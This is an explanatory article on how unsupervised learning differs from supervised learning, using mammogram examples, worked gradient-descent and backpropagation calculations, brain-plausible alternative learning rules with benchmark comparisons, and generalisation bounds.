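# Learning without labels: how unsupervised learning differs from supervised learning, and why it is hard to engineer

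## What supervised and unsupervised learning are

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that improve at a task by processing data. In supervised learning, every item of training data comes with the correct answer, and the program learns to give the right answer for new items. In unsupervised learning, the items come without answers, and the program has to find structure in them, such as groups of similar items or features that tend to occur together. Both approaches are decades old. The large language models behind today's chatbots are trained mostly on text that nobody labeled with answers.

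In *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning*, Love (2026) explains the difference with mammograms, the X-ray images doctors use to screen for breast cancer. Mammograms are a good example because researchers have trained programs on them both ways.

### Mammograms with answers

A radiology student looks at a mammogram, decides whether it shows a tumour, and then hears the correct answer from a teacher. To train a program in the same way, researchers collect many mammograms and attach "tumour" or "no tumour" to each. Each mammogram is an example, and the attached answer is its label. The program is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Here the input is an image x, and the output is an estimate of P(tumour | x), the probability of a tumour given that image. The output also depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. A modern network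 has millions or billions of them.

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is. For a yes-or-no question, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. If a patient has a tumour, a model that put the probability of a tumour at 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and a model that put it at 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples. Most modern systems do this by gradient descent, which changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

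A label is somebody's record of the answer. The answer itself, such as whether a woman has cancer, is the ground truth. A label can be wrong if a radiologist overlooks something, and checking it takes time. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* counted a case as positive if pathology confirmed cancer within 39 months of the mammogram, and as negative only if the mammogram and another taken at least 24 months later both looked normal. Expert readers then drew a box around each lesion. The work and waiting needed to get trustworthy labels are the practical reason for wanting to learn without them.

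### Mammograms without answers

Without labels, the learner can still sort the images by what they have in common, and Love notes that the resulting groups might or might not match tumours.

K-means, the best-known sorting method, groups images without using labels. It treats each image as a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space. The user picks a number of groups, k, and the program places k centres in the space. It assigns every image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the images assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This procedure lowers a loss, the sum of the squared distances between the images and their centres. It uses no information about which images show tumours, so the groups follow whatever makes the images differ most, which in mammograms is rarely a small tumour.

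Tissue density is a more likely candidate. In *An Unsupervised Deep Learning Framework for Quantitative Breast Density Estimation from Mammograms*, Alhusari and Dhou (2026) used a network to divide the central part of each breast image into two clusters, dense tissue and fatty tissue. They then used expert labels to set the cut-off between dense and fatty breasts, and the results agreed with the experts in 71% of cases on one public dataset and 79% on another. They excluded malignant images because tumours often resemble dense tissue. The network would presumably have put a tumour in the dense cluster, along with a lot of healthy tissue.

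The groups can also reflect differences of no medical interest. In *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) trained a network on about 220,000 mammograms without diagnostic labels. The network turns each image into a representation, a list of numbers used in place of the image in later computation. When the team plotted the representations, those from the same make of scanner clustered together. A simple classifier could identify the scanner from the representation alone, with 85% accuracy averaged over the scanners.

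Representations matter because people reuse them for the task they actually care about, called the downstream task. Roschewitz and colleagues wanted to grade breast density, so they froze the network and trained a small classifier on top of it. This last step from representation to answer, called the readout, needed labels. To reduce the clustering by scanner, they also used a second model to generate a version of each mammogram as another scanner would have taken it, and trained the network to give both versions similar representations. Accuracy at guessing the scanner fell to 68%. With about 2,200 labelled images, density grading improved by 3% on one of the rarer scanners, but the advantage slowly faded as the number of labels grew.

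The team had changed the network's inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one explanation over others that fit the data equally well. The same archive of mammograms can be grouped by density, by scanner and perhaps by tumour, and the images alone do not determine which grouping is right. Labels help a good deal, but they do not remove the problem. *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of k-means to small patches of mammograms, using representations from Mirai, a model that other researchers had trained to predict cancer risk. Some of the clusters associated with higher risk contained dense tissue or tiny calcium deposits, while others contained mostly skin markers or the clips that doctors leave after a biopsy. A clip does carry information about risk, since an earlier concern led to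 the biopsy, but it is not a feature of the tissue.

### The problem and the algorithm

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, points out that "supervised" names both a class of problems and the family of methods people use to solve them. Much confusion comes from mixing up the two. Bröker, Holt and colleagues (2024) keep them separate in *Demystifying unsupervised learning*. Their paper is mainly about human learning, where practice without feedback can make people worse, but their definitions also apply to machines. The kind of learning problem depends chiefly on whether someone supplies the right answers with the data. The learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the parameters.

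Self-supervised learning is hard to classify without this distinction. Suppose a model learns to fill in a hidden patch of a mammogram from the rest of the image. The problem is unsupervised because no radiologist has labelled the image for tumours. But the algorithm has everything it would have in supervised learning: an input (the visible part), a target (the hidden patch), a loss that compares the model's output with the target, and gradient descent to lower that loss. Language models learn from text in the same way, with the next word as the target. *Unsupervised and Predictive Learning* (McAllester, 2017), a set of lecture slides, treats the next word as a "label" and calls the task "mathematically a labeling problem". The slides then define unsupervised learning as learning from data available in massive quantities, and acknowledge that this is not a mathematical definition.

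The hidden patch is the correct answer to what that part of the image looks like, but not to whether the woman has cancer. A model can get very good at predicting patches without anyone having checked whether it can detect cancer, and most of the difficulties of learning without labels start from this gap between what the model is trained to predict and what people want to know.

The traffic also runs the other way, with unsupervised methods solving supervised problems. Allerbo and Schön (2025), in *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, begin with points that belong to four classes. They strip off the labels, let a clustering method draw the borders between four groups, fix the borders, and only then use the labels to name the groups. The general version rests on the fact that many models predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels:

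ŷ = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ

Here the y's are the labels of the n training examples, and the weights s are how much each label counts for the new case. A nearest-neighbour method, for example, averages the labels of the old mammograms most similar to the new one, and it can measure similarity from the images alone. Allerbo and Schön chose all the parameters of several such models, including neural networks, without using the labels, and the models performed about as well as versions trained normally. They conclude that the difference between the two kinds of learning is "less fundamental than it may appear", though they don't recommend training models this way in practice. The result depends on similar inputs having similar labels. If the mammograms had fallen into groups by scanner, revealing the diagnoses afterwards would only show that every group contained both kinds of case.

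In semi-supervised learning, some examples have labels but usually most do not. Many practical systems use unlabelled and labelled data in separate stages. For example, *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a model that learned first from unlabelled mammograms and then from clinical labels. In reinforcement learning, the system chooses actions and receives a reward, a score for how well things went, but is not shown the correct action.

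### From one feature to all of them

One can also treat the label as simply one more feature of the example, next to brightness, texture and the rest. Love and Jones (2006), in *The Emergence of Multiple Learning Systems*, built a model of human category learning on this idea. The model tries to reproduce every feature of an example, and its loss is

E = ½ Σ δᵢ (Sᵢ − Oᵢ)²

where Sᵢ is the true value of feature i, Oᵢ is the model's output for it, and δᵢ is a weight for how much that feature matters to the learner's goal. The weights are never negative and they add up to 1.

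Suppose a mammogram has ten features, one of which is the presence of a tumour. If all the weight is on the tumour, a model that misses one completely (S = 1, O = 0) incurs an error of 0.5, and mistakes about other features add nothing. This is pure supervised classification. If the weight is spread evenly, at 0.1 per feature, the missed tumour adds 0.05 to the error, the same as an equally bad mistake about brightness. This is the unsupervised end, where the model has to capture how all the features relate to one another. The weights can also be set anywhere between these two extremes.

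Love and Jones suspected that the two ends are "likely cartoons" of how people learn, since people learning to classify things also pick up other regularities along the way. In their simulation they put 0.9 of the weight on the category label and spread the rest evenly. The task came from an experiment in which people sorted simple figures by a rule with a few exceptions, and the model reproduced the main finding, that people recognise the exceptions better afterwards. A mixed goal is therefore compatible with human behaviour, but the 0.9 is not an estimate of how much weight people give the label, because the researchers chose settings that made the simulation easy to interpret.

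Supervised and unsupervised learning lie on a continuum of goals. Even at the end where all features are weighted evenly, the tumour label is still in the data as one of ten features. A hospital archive without diagnoses has no such label, and changing the weights can't add one. So although the goals differ by degree, Bröker and colleagues' question of whether anyone supplies the answer can still be settled in most cases.

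### How the terms shifted, and an objection to them

Methods for unlabelled data are decades old. According to Love, the name "k-means" first appeared in a 1967 paper by J. MacQueen. In 1982 Teuvo Kohonen described self-organizing maps, which arrange inputs on a grid so that similar ones end up close together. These methods summarised data well enough, but the striking successes of the 2010s in recognising photographs and speech came from supervised learning with very large labelled datasets.

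By 2016 it was common to call unsupervised learning the great unsolved problem of AI. O'Reilly's *Unsupervised Learning in the Machine Learning Ecosystem* opens by quoting Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning was the cake, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry, and nobody yet knew how to make the cake. Loukides (2016), in *To supervise or not to supervise in AI?*, agreed that the problem was unsolved but doubted that it was so central, because children get constant correction and naming from the people around them. The view that the problem was unsolved is now out of date, at least for text, because predicting words in unlabelled text became the foundation of today's language models.

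The terminology changed along with the methods. LeCun titled a keynote talk in 2016 "Predictive Learning" and one on similar ideas in 2019 "Self-Supervised Learning", explaining that "unsupervised" was "both a loaded and confusing term". In *Rethinking supervised learning*, Hernandez-Garcia (2020) cites this change as evidence that such terms are closer to brand names than to scientific categories. The paper's more serious objection is that every learning method relies on prior knowledge. For example, k-means assumes that points close together in its space are alike, and a network trained to ignore changes of colour reflects a human judgement that colour does not matter. Hernandez-Garcia therefore concludes that "purely unsupervised learning is an illusion" and that the newer methods are all varieties of supervised learning.

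The premise is right, as the mammogram example shows, because somebody had to decide that differences between scanners should not count. The conclusion is harder to accept. Hernandez-Garcia treats prior knowledge as a form of supervision, but by that definition every method is supervised, and the word no longer distinguishes between them. Yet it still matters a great deal to a hospital whether it needs a pathology result for each image or only the images.

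Lao (2026), in *Position*, revives the objection but keeps the old terms. Unlabelled data still reflect human choices, since a photographer centred the object and a curator kept the picture. The training method adds further choices, such as treating a picture and its mirror image as equivalent, which is harmless for most objects but wrong for road signs. Lao also found that the share of papers with "unsupervised" in the title at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, fell from nearly 4% in 2021 to about 1% in 2025. Over the same years, the papers that did use the word increasingly relied on models that others had already trained. Lao proposes that authors state which data they selected, which differences they told the model to ignore, and which earlier models they built on. Alhusari and Dhou would have to report that they left out the malignant images, which they already do. Roschewitz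 and colleagues would have to list a network that started from parameters already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into classes.

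## How gradient descent adjusts a network, and whether brains do the same

Supervised and self-supervised training usually change a model's parameters by the same procedure, gradient descent. For a parameter θ the rule is

new θ = old θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

L is the loss, and ∂L/∂θ is its slope with respect to the parameter θ, meaning how quickly the loss would rise if θ rose slightly. The list of slopes for all the parameters is the gradient. The step size η is a small number that an engineer chooses. When the slope is positive, the rule lowers θ to reduce the loss.

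### One step with a label and one without

Suppose software has reduced a mammogram to two numbers, 2 and 1, which give the brightness of two neighbouring patches. A radiologist has labelled the image 1, for "tumour". The model multiplies each number by a parameter called a weight and adds the results:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at 0.5, so the prediction ŷ is 1.5. (A real classifier would turn this score into a probability, but the arithmetic is shorter without that step.) With the loss ½(error)², an error of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.125.

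The slope for each weight is the error times that weight's input, so the gradient is (0.5 × 2, 0.5 × 1) = (1.0, 0.5). With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The new prediction is 0.4 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.25, which halves the error.

Without the radiologist, the model can still learn by predicting the second patch's brightness from the first's, using a single weight that starts at 0.8. It predicts 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the actual brightness is 1, so the error is 0.6 and the gradient is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient gives a new weight of 0.8 − 0.12 = 0.68. The new prediction is 1.36, which reduces the error to 0.36.

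The rule is the same in both cases. The only difference is that the target came from a radiologist in the first and from the image in the second.

The step size matters in both cases. In the labelled example, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 5η, which is 0.5 when η is 0.1. At η = 0.4 the error would alternate between +0.5 and −0.5 forever, and at larger values of η it would grow. Engineers also average the gradient over a batch of examples, often a few hundred, because a step that reduces the error on one mammogram may not reduce it on the next.

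### What the gradient leaves open

The model's designer, not the update rule, determines what the model should predict. Here the designer chose to have it predict the second patch from the first, but gradient descent would also have worked on a loss for predicting the first patch from the second, or the make of the scanner.

Gradient descent also depends on data that it does not supply. If an archive contains no images of a rare cancer, no training step will adjust the network in response to that cancer. Training on new images can also undo what the network learned from older ones.

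A falling loss also does not guarantee that the objective was the right one. In the unlabelled example, a weight of 0.5 would predict the second patch perfectly but give the hospital no information about the tumour.

These gaps also occur in methods that don't use gradients. K-means lowers its loss without computing a gradient or using a step size. For example, suppose four points lie on a line at 1, 2, 9 and 10, and two centres start at 1 and 2. The points at 2, 9 and 10 are nearest to the second centre, so it moves to their average, 7. The point at 2 is now nearer to the first centre and changes groups. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and after that nothing changes. The loss, which is the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre, has fallen from 113 to 1.

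Averaging finds the best centre for a group in one step, because no other position has a smaller sum of squared distances to the group's members. In a deep network, the best value for one weight depends on all the others, so training has to improve the weights in many small steps. K-means would have split the points in two whether or not the two groups were meaningful.

### Backpropagation through two layers

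In the examples above, each weight acts directly on the prediction. Most weights in a deep network act on it only through later layers, so finding their slopes takes more work. The smallest network with this problem has one hidden unit between its input and its output:

a = v·x,  h = σ(a),  ŷ = w·h

The network multiplies the input x by the weight v on the way to the hidden unit, and multiplies the unit's activity h by the weight w on the way to the output. The activation function σ is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, the two layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication.

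Let x = 2, v = 0.5, w = 1.5 and the target y = 1. Then h is 1, the prediction is 1.5 and the error is 0.5. The slope for w is easy to compute because w acts directly on the output. It is the error times h, the activity that w multiplies, so it equals 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The weight v acts at one remove. Raising v raises h, and raising h raises the prediction. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the effects along this path:

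∂L/∂v = (ŷ − y) × w × σ′(a) × x = 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 × 2 = 1.5

Here σ′(a) is the slope of the activation function, which is 1 for an active ReLU unit and 0 for an inactive one. The product of the first three factors, 0.75, is the hidden unit's share of the error. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 1.45 and v becomes 0.35, which lowers the prediction from 1.5 to 1.015.

Backpropagation is this calculation carried out for a whole network, starting at the output and working back. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, write the general step as

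δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(aₗ)

where δₗ is the list of errors for the units in layer l, and Wₗ₊₁ is the table of weights leading from that layer to the next. The ᵀ flips the table so that it carries signals from output to input, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The slope for any weight is then the error of the unit it leads to, times the activity of the unit it comes from.

Backpropagation computes the gradient that gradient descent uses. It works backward through the network, calculating each layer's errors from those already computed for the layer after it. One backward sweep therefore gives the slopes for every parameter, and takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. Changing each parameter slightly and rerunning the network to measure the effect would instead take billions of runs for a single step in a large model.

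### Why brains probably do something else

Brains also learn by changing the strength of connections between neurons. When someone throws a ball badly, the mistake could come from any of a vast number of these connections. Working out which ones to change is called the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it for machines, but there are three well-known reasons to doubt that neurons do the same calculation.

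One problem is that the hidden unit's error depends on the forward weight w, which supplies the factor of 1.5. Synapses carry signals in only one direction, so to run backpropagation, a brain would need a second set of connections leading back from the output. Their strengths would have to match those of the forward connections and stay matched as learning changed them. Stephen Grossberg raised this objection in 1987, and Francis Crick did so in 1989. Ikemoto (2026), in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, calls it the weight transport problem and points out that it also makes backpropagation awkward to build into specialised chips.

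Another difference is that, as far as neuroscientists know, a synapse changes according to nearby activity, whereas under backpropagation the change to an early weight depends on every later layer. Innocenti (2025), in the thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, attributes several of backpropagation's practical limits to this dependence, including its high memory use and the difficulty of updating layers in parallel.

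The third difficulty is timing. The network has to finish its forward pass, store all the activities, send errors back in order and only then change the weights. Seely and Gould (2026) conclude in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* that biological circuits cannot implement backpropagation, "at least not exactly".

A learning rule can be useful without computing the exact gradient. When changes are small, the loss falls as long as the combined change points less than 90 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent. So if practice improves performance on some measure through many small changes to synapses, those changes must align at least partly with the gradient of that measure. Researchers have proposed several ways neurons might arrive at such changes, but the question remains open.

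### Feedback through random or estimated weights

Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random connections, so the feedback weights don't have to match the forward weights. In the two-layer example, if the feedback connection is 0.8 instead of 1.5, the slope for v comes out as 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8. After one step the prediction is 1.22, a smaller improvement than with backpropagation. If the connection is −0.8, v moves the wrong way and the prediction worsens to 1.68. In a network with many units, the forward weights tend to become partly aligned with the fixed feedback weights during training, which makes the feedback more useful.

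Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every hidden layer, each through its own random table of weights, so no layer has to wait for the one after it. Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed table is too crude for deep networks, because the correct feedback changes with the input and with the state of all the later layers. They give each hidden layer a small helper network that learns to predict the label from that layer's activity, and they use the helper's slopes to translate the output error. This reduces the weight transport problem but does not eliminate it, because the helpers have two layers and learn by ordinary gradients.

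Ikemoto keeps backpropagation's structure and estimates the missing weights from noise. If a hidden unit's activity jitters by 0.1 and the input to the next unit jitters by 0.15 in step with it, the weight between them must be 1.5. The method needs no access to the weight itself, and Ikemoto's networks already need noise to work. In a modest test on part of MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits that is among the easiest benchmarks in the field, networks with up to four hidden layers came within two percentage points of backpropagation.

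### Letting the network settle

Predictive coding began as a theory of perception in which each level of the visual system predicts the activity of the level below. In the version for classification, predictions run from input to output, and the activities are free to move away from them. Training fixes the output at the target and lets the hidden activities settle wherever the total squared error is lowest. For the two-layer example, that total is

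E = ½(y − w·h)² + ½(h − σ(v·x))²

Backpropagation would leave h at 1. Here h settles at about 0.77, between the value that its input predicts, 1, and the value that would give the right output, 0.67. The weights then change to reduce the remaining errors. The slopes are 0.12 for w and 0.46 for v, compared with 0.5 and 1.5 under backpropagation. The weights therefore move in a similar but not identical direction to backpropagation's, and one step brings the prediction down to 1.35.

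Each weight now changes according to the activity and the error at its two ends, and the network needs no separate backward sweep. However, the standard version still uses the forward weight w to set how strongly the output error affects h. Predictive coding therefore does not automatically answer the objection about copied weights, although Seely and Gould note that relaxed versions avoid using w this way.

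Seely and Gould's own contribution is to make the settling end at the backpropagation gradient. Each layer keeps a running total of its prediction errors and feeds that total back into its activity. In the two-layer example, the hidden activity eventually returns to 1 and the total settles at a magnitude of 0.75, exactly the error that backpropagation assigned to the hidden unit. They proved that the method reaches the exact gradient in linear networks and tested it experimentally in other networks.

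Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, estimates the gradient by comparing a network's settled states. The network first settles without the target. Then a weak force of strength β nudges the output towards the target, and the network settles again. The resulting small shifts, divided by β, approximate the gradient. In the two-layer example, β = 0.01 gives the hidden unit an error of 0.726, compared with the true value of 0.75. Nudging once towards the target and once away from it, and taking half the difference, gives 0.751.

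In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) applied this two-sided nudge to a predictive coding network, which is convenient because an ordinary forward pass gives the network's state without the target. They are mainly interested in analogue hardware that could settle by its own physics, and they acknowledge that a rule comparing two separate states is harder to justify as neuroscience.

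### Training each layer by itself

Forward-Forward, an algorithm Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, sends no error between layers. Each layer has its own loss, based on its "goodness", which is the sum of its squared activities. The layer learns to produce high goodness for positive examples and low goodness for negative ones. In Hinton's supervised version, each example is an image with a label written into it, correct for positive examples and wrong for negative ones.

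Nothing has to travel back through the network, so the objections about copied weights and distant information largely disappear. But early layers get no signal about what would help later ones. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) builds a strong version for image recognition to measure the effect of this missing signal. Each layer predicts the class from its own squared activities, and a final classifier combines features from several layers.

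### How far the alternatives scale

The table compares some of these methods with backpropagation. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 colour photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The full ImageNet task has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet and VGG are standard designs for image networks.

| Method | Task and network | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
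|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment with helpers (Lin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 in 16 modules | 81.5% | 92.2% |
| Feedback alignment with helpers (Lin and colleagues) | ImageNet, ResNet-32 in 3 modules | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| Equilibrium propagation with predictive coding (Kerjan and colleagues) | ImageNet, 10-layer VGG | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| Forward-Forward (Chen) | CIFAR-10, 8-layer VGG | 91.3% | 93.7% |
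| Forward-Forward (Chen) | CIFAR-100, 8-layer VGG | 67.3% | 73.2% |

The ImageNet figure for feedback alignment overstates how well the method works. Lin and colleagues split the network into three modules and used ordinary backpropagation inside each one, so the new feedback was needed only between modules. With 16 modules, the network scored more than ten points below backpropagation on CIFAR-10, a far easier task. The helpers still made a large difference. Without them, direct feedback alignment reached 60.6% in the 16-module test, and a small vision transformer (another standard design) classified less than 1% of ImageNet images correctly. With helpers, the transformer reached 66.3%, compared with 73.6% for backpropagation.

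Lin and colleagues put the backward computation for ResNet-32 at 0.78 milliseconds per step, compared with 3.45 for backpropagation. The 0.78 figure is the time for the slowest single layer, so it holds only if all the layers run at once.

Until recently, predictive coding worked poorly in deep networks. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) compared VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the standard method was about as accurate as backpropagation at five layers but lost accuracy at seven and ten. In the deeper networks, the errors were very unevenly distributed across layers, and a correction that evened them out restored the accuracy. Innocenti trained networks of more than 100 layers on simple classification tasks, but in October 2025 still described ImageNet as an unmet challenge for deep networks trained this way. Seely and Gould matched backpropagation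 in networks of up to 128 layers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they achieved higher accuracy than standard predictive coding but lower accuracy than backpropagation.

The June 2026 result from Kerjan and colleagues is an advance, and the closest match to backpropagation on full-size ImageNet among these experiments. The correct class was missing from their network's top five guesses for 13.23% of images, compared with 12.20% for backpropagation. But training took 18 days on one graphics processor, compared with 36 hours for backpropagation. A faster scheme with a single nudge took 10 days and had an error of 14.02%. Better code could narrow the gap in training time, though the network would still have to settle repeatedly for every batch.

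Part of this delay is unavoidable for any rule that only passes messages between neighbours. In a chain of 128 layers, information about the error at the output needs 127 exchanges to reach the first layer. *SpatialPC* (Prada, Matsumoto and Mali, 2026) proves that, for every such rule, the number of exchanges must grow at least in proportion to the square root of N when N units fill a flat sheet at constant density, and at least in proportion to the cube root of N when they fill a solid block.

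They also showed how to come close to the limit by folding a long chain back and forth across a grid, so that short links connect distant parts of it. In a chain of 65,536 units folded this way, every unit was within 258 links of the output. A trained version with 256 units scored 97.6% on MNIST and 88.1% on Fashion-MNIST, matching a 128-layer network trained by backpropagation. The limit only concerns when information about the error can first arrive, and in the experiments the updates kept getting more accurate for some time after that.

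Forward-Forward can also use more memory and run more slowly than backpropagation, even though people have promoted it as a way to save memory. Backpropagation has to store the activities of every layer until the backward sweep, while a layer that trains by itself does not. Chen compared the two methods on a laptop graphics processor with 8 gigabytes of memory. Forward-Forward used 7.90 gigabytes and processed 138 images a second. Backpropagation used 4.18 gigabytes and processed 157 images a second with a standard trick, splitting each batch into smaller pieces.

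Comparisons like these favour backpropagation to some extent, because today's processors suit it. In their survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) found that the largest demonstrated systems still rely on backpropagation or close relatives of it, and attribute this partly to hardware built for large, regular batches of arithmetic. Innocenti thinks local rules may become competitive only on other kinds of chip, but Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether predictive coding networks would run efficiently on analogue hardware.

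None of this shows which rule, if any, the brain uses. Lin and colleagues directly compared artificial networks with recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys making decisions. Once the networks performed the task well, those trained with the helper method had internal activity closer to the recordings than those trained with backpropagation. This result is suggestive at best, because it rests on one dataset and three training runs, and because different learning rules can produce similar activity.

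### Would another rule remove the need for labels?

All the results in the table came from training with labels. Lin and colleagues' helpers learn to predict the label, Kerjan and colleagues nudge the output towards it, and every layer in Chen's network has a loss that depends on it. These methods change how the error reaches the weights, but they still measure the error against an answer that a person supplied.

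Backpropagation also works without labels. Chen cites a 2020 network that backpropagation had trained without labels, and which scored 75.6% on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, with only a simple readout trained on labels. Chen's own network, which used labels but a different learning rule, reached 49.4%. The gap is not a fair measure of the two rules, because the 2020 network was a much deeper ResNet, and Chen lists a newer Forward-Forward method that reaches 73.0%.

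Kerjan and colleagues ran a cleaner test, varying the loss and the learning rule separately. They trained the same network on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, using either squared error or cross-entropy (the −log p loss). With equilibrium propagation, the error rate was 70.8% for squared error and 60.0% for cross-entropy. With backpropagation, it was 70.7% and 59.8%. Changing the loss therefore shifted the error rate by almost 11 points, while changing the rule shifted it by at most 0.2. Both losses used labels, so these results are not direct evidence about learning without them, but they do suggest that work on the loss can improve a network far more than work on the rule.

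The best argument for the opposite view comes from versions of the local rules that don't use labels. The original form of predictive coding is one, because its target is the sensory input itself. Chen's survey of results includes a version of Forward-Forward that makes its positive and negative examples from unlabelled images. It reached 80.8% on CIFAR-10 with a readout trained on labels. SoftHebb, in which units compete to respond and strengthen the connections that were active when they won, reached 80.3% on the same dataset, also with a readout trained on labels.

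These systems learn without labels or backpropagation, but people still had to choose what they would learn. For Forward-Forward, somebody decided which images should count as positive and negative pairs, and for predictive coding, somebody decided that the network should predict its input. Backpropagation could minimise a loss built on either choice. SoftHebb differs slightly because its objective is built into the competition between units, so choosing the rule means choosing what the network will learn. But the competition doesn't ensure that the resulting features will be the ones a doctor needs. Al Mubasher and Awad's classification also lists the source of a system's objective separately from how the system assigns credit.

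The choice of rule may also matter because two rules can lower the same loss and still arrive at different networks, and so differ in inductive bias. Innocenti reports suggestions that predictive coding learns faster than backpropagation and better handles a continuous stream of experience, as animals must, but adds that researchers have not observed these advantages consistently. A local rule might also save a great deal of energy on the right hardware. A better update rule could make artificial learning more like biological learning, but it would not solve the problem of what to learn from unlabelled data.

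## Why success is not guaranteed without labels

A model that makes few mistakes on a large enough set of labelled examples will almost certainly make few mistakes on new ones. The proof takes about three lines. No comparable theorem guarantees that a model trained without labels will do well at the task people want it for, although many do.

### The guarantee for labelled data

Suppose a hospital has n labelled mammograms and a finite set F of candidate functions, each of which answers "tumour" or "no tumour" for any mammogram. A function's training error is the share of the n mammograms it gets wrong, and its test error is the share it would get wrong among all future patients. If the n mammograms are independent random samples from the same population as the future patients, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in F satisfies

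test error ≤ training error + √((ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Here |F| is the number of functions, ln is the natural logarithm, and δ is the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the inequality fails.

The proof begins with a single function, fixed before anyone looks at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its training error is more than ε below its test error is at most e^(−2nε²). Training picks a function after looking at the data, so the proof has to cover every function in F at once. The chance that at least one of them has a training error that far below its test error is at most |F| × e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula.

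If 1,000 bits are enough to specify any function in F, then F contains at most 2^1000 functions, and ln|F| is at most about 693. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3. With 10,000 labelled mammograms, the square root is 0.19, so a function with a training error of 5% has a test error of at most 24%. With 1,000,000 mammograms, the square root is 0.019, and the test error is at most 7%. 2^1000 is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only its logarithm enters the formula.

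The guarantee holds only if the training and test data come from the same distribution. If the hospital buys a new make of scanner, the new images come from a different distribution and the bound no longer applies to them. The examples also have to be independent, so ten images of one patient do not count as ten examples. The bound limits only the gap between training and test error. If someone had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, the best function in F would still have a training error near 50% on a large sample, and the bound would correctly guarantee no lower error on test data.

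This version of the bound is useless for large networks. A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each takes 16 million bits to specify. With a million examples, the square root is then about 2.4, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Yet such networks often do well on new data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains this with an equally old bound that replaces ln|F| with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is a weight assigned to each function h in advance and the weights sum to at most 1. Equal weights of 1/|F| give the original formula. If functions with shorter descriptions get more weight, the bound depends on how far the trained network can be compressed rather than on its number of parameters. With a million examples, a network that compressed to 10,000 bits would have a gap of at most about 0.06.

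Wilson uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference for simple solutions that does not rule out any others. This bias helps only if training finds compressible networks, which it often does on real datasets, according to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023).

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) applied the same kind of bound to language models. So self-supervised learning comes with a guarantee for its own objective, such as filling in hidden patches of new mammograms, but not for detecting cancer.

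### Sutskever's answer: learning as compression

An unsupervised learner optimises one objective, while its users care about another. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed this gap in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. He accepted that unsupervised learning works in practice, but asked why anyone should have expected it to.

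Sutskever started with distribution matching, a special case in which unlabelled data clearly can be enough. The learner has two datasets, X and Y, with no record of which items correspond, and looks for a function that makes the X data statistically similar to the Y data. Breaking a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, is a simple example. A codebreaker with a long coded message and some unrelated English text can look for the substitution that makes the message resemble English. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible substitutions, but for a long message usually only one works. He suggested that translation could work similarly, with the learner looking for a function that turns English sentences into text with the statistics of French.

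Distribution matching fails when the data are symmetric. If the hidden message is a series of fair coin tosses, swapping heads and tails leaves its statistics unchanged, so no amount of data will show whether the cipher swapped them.

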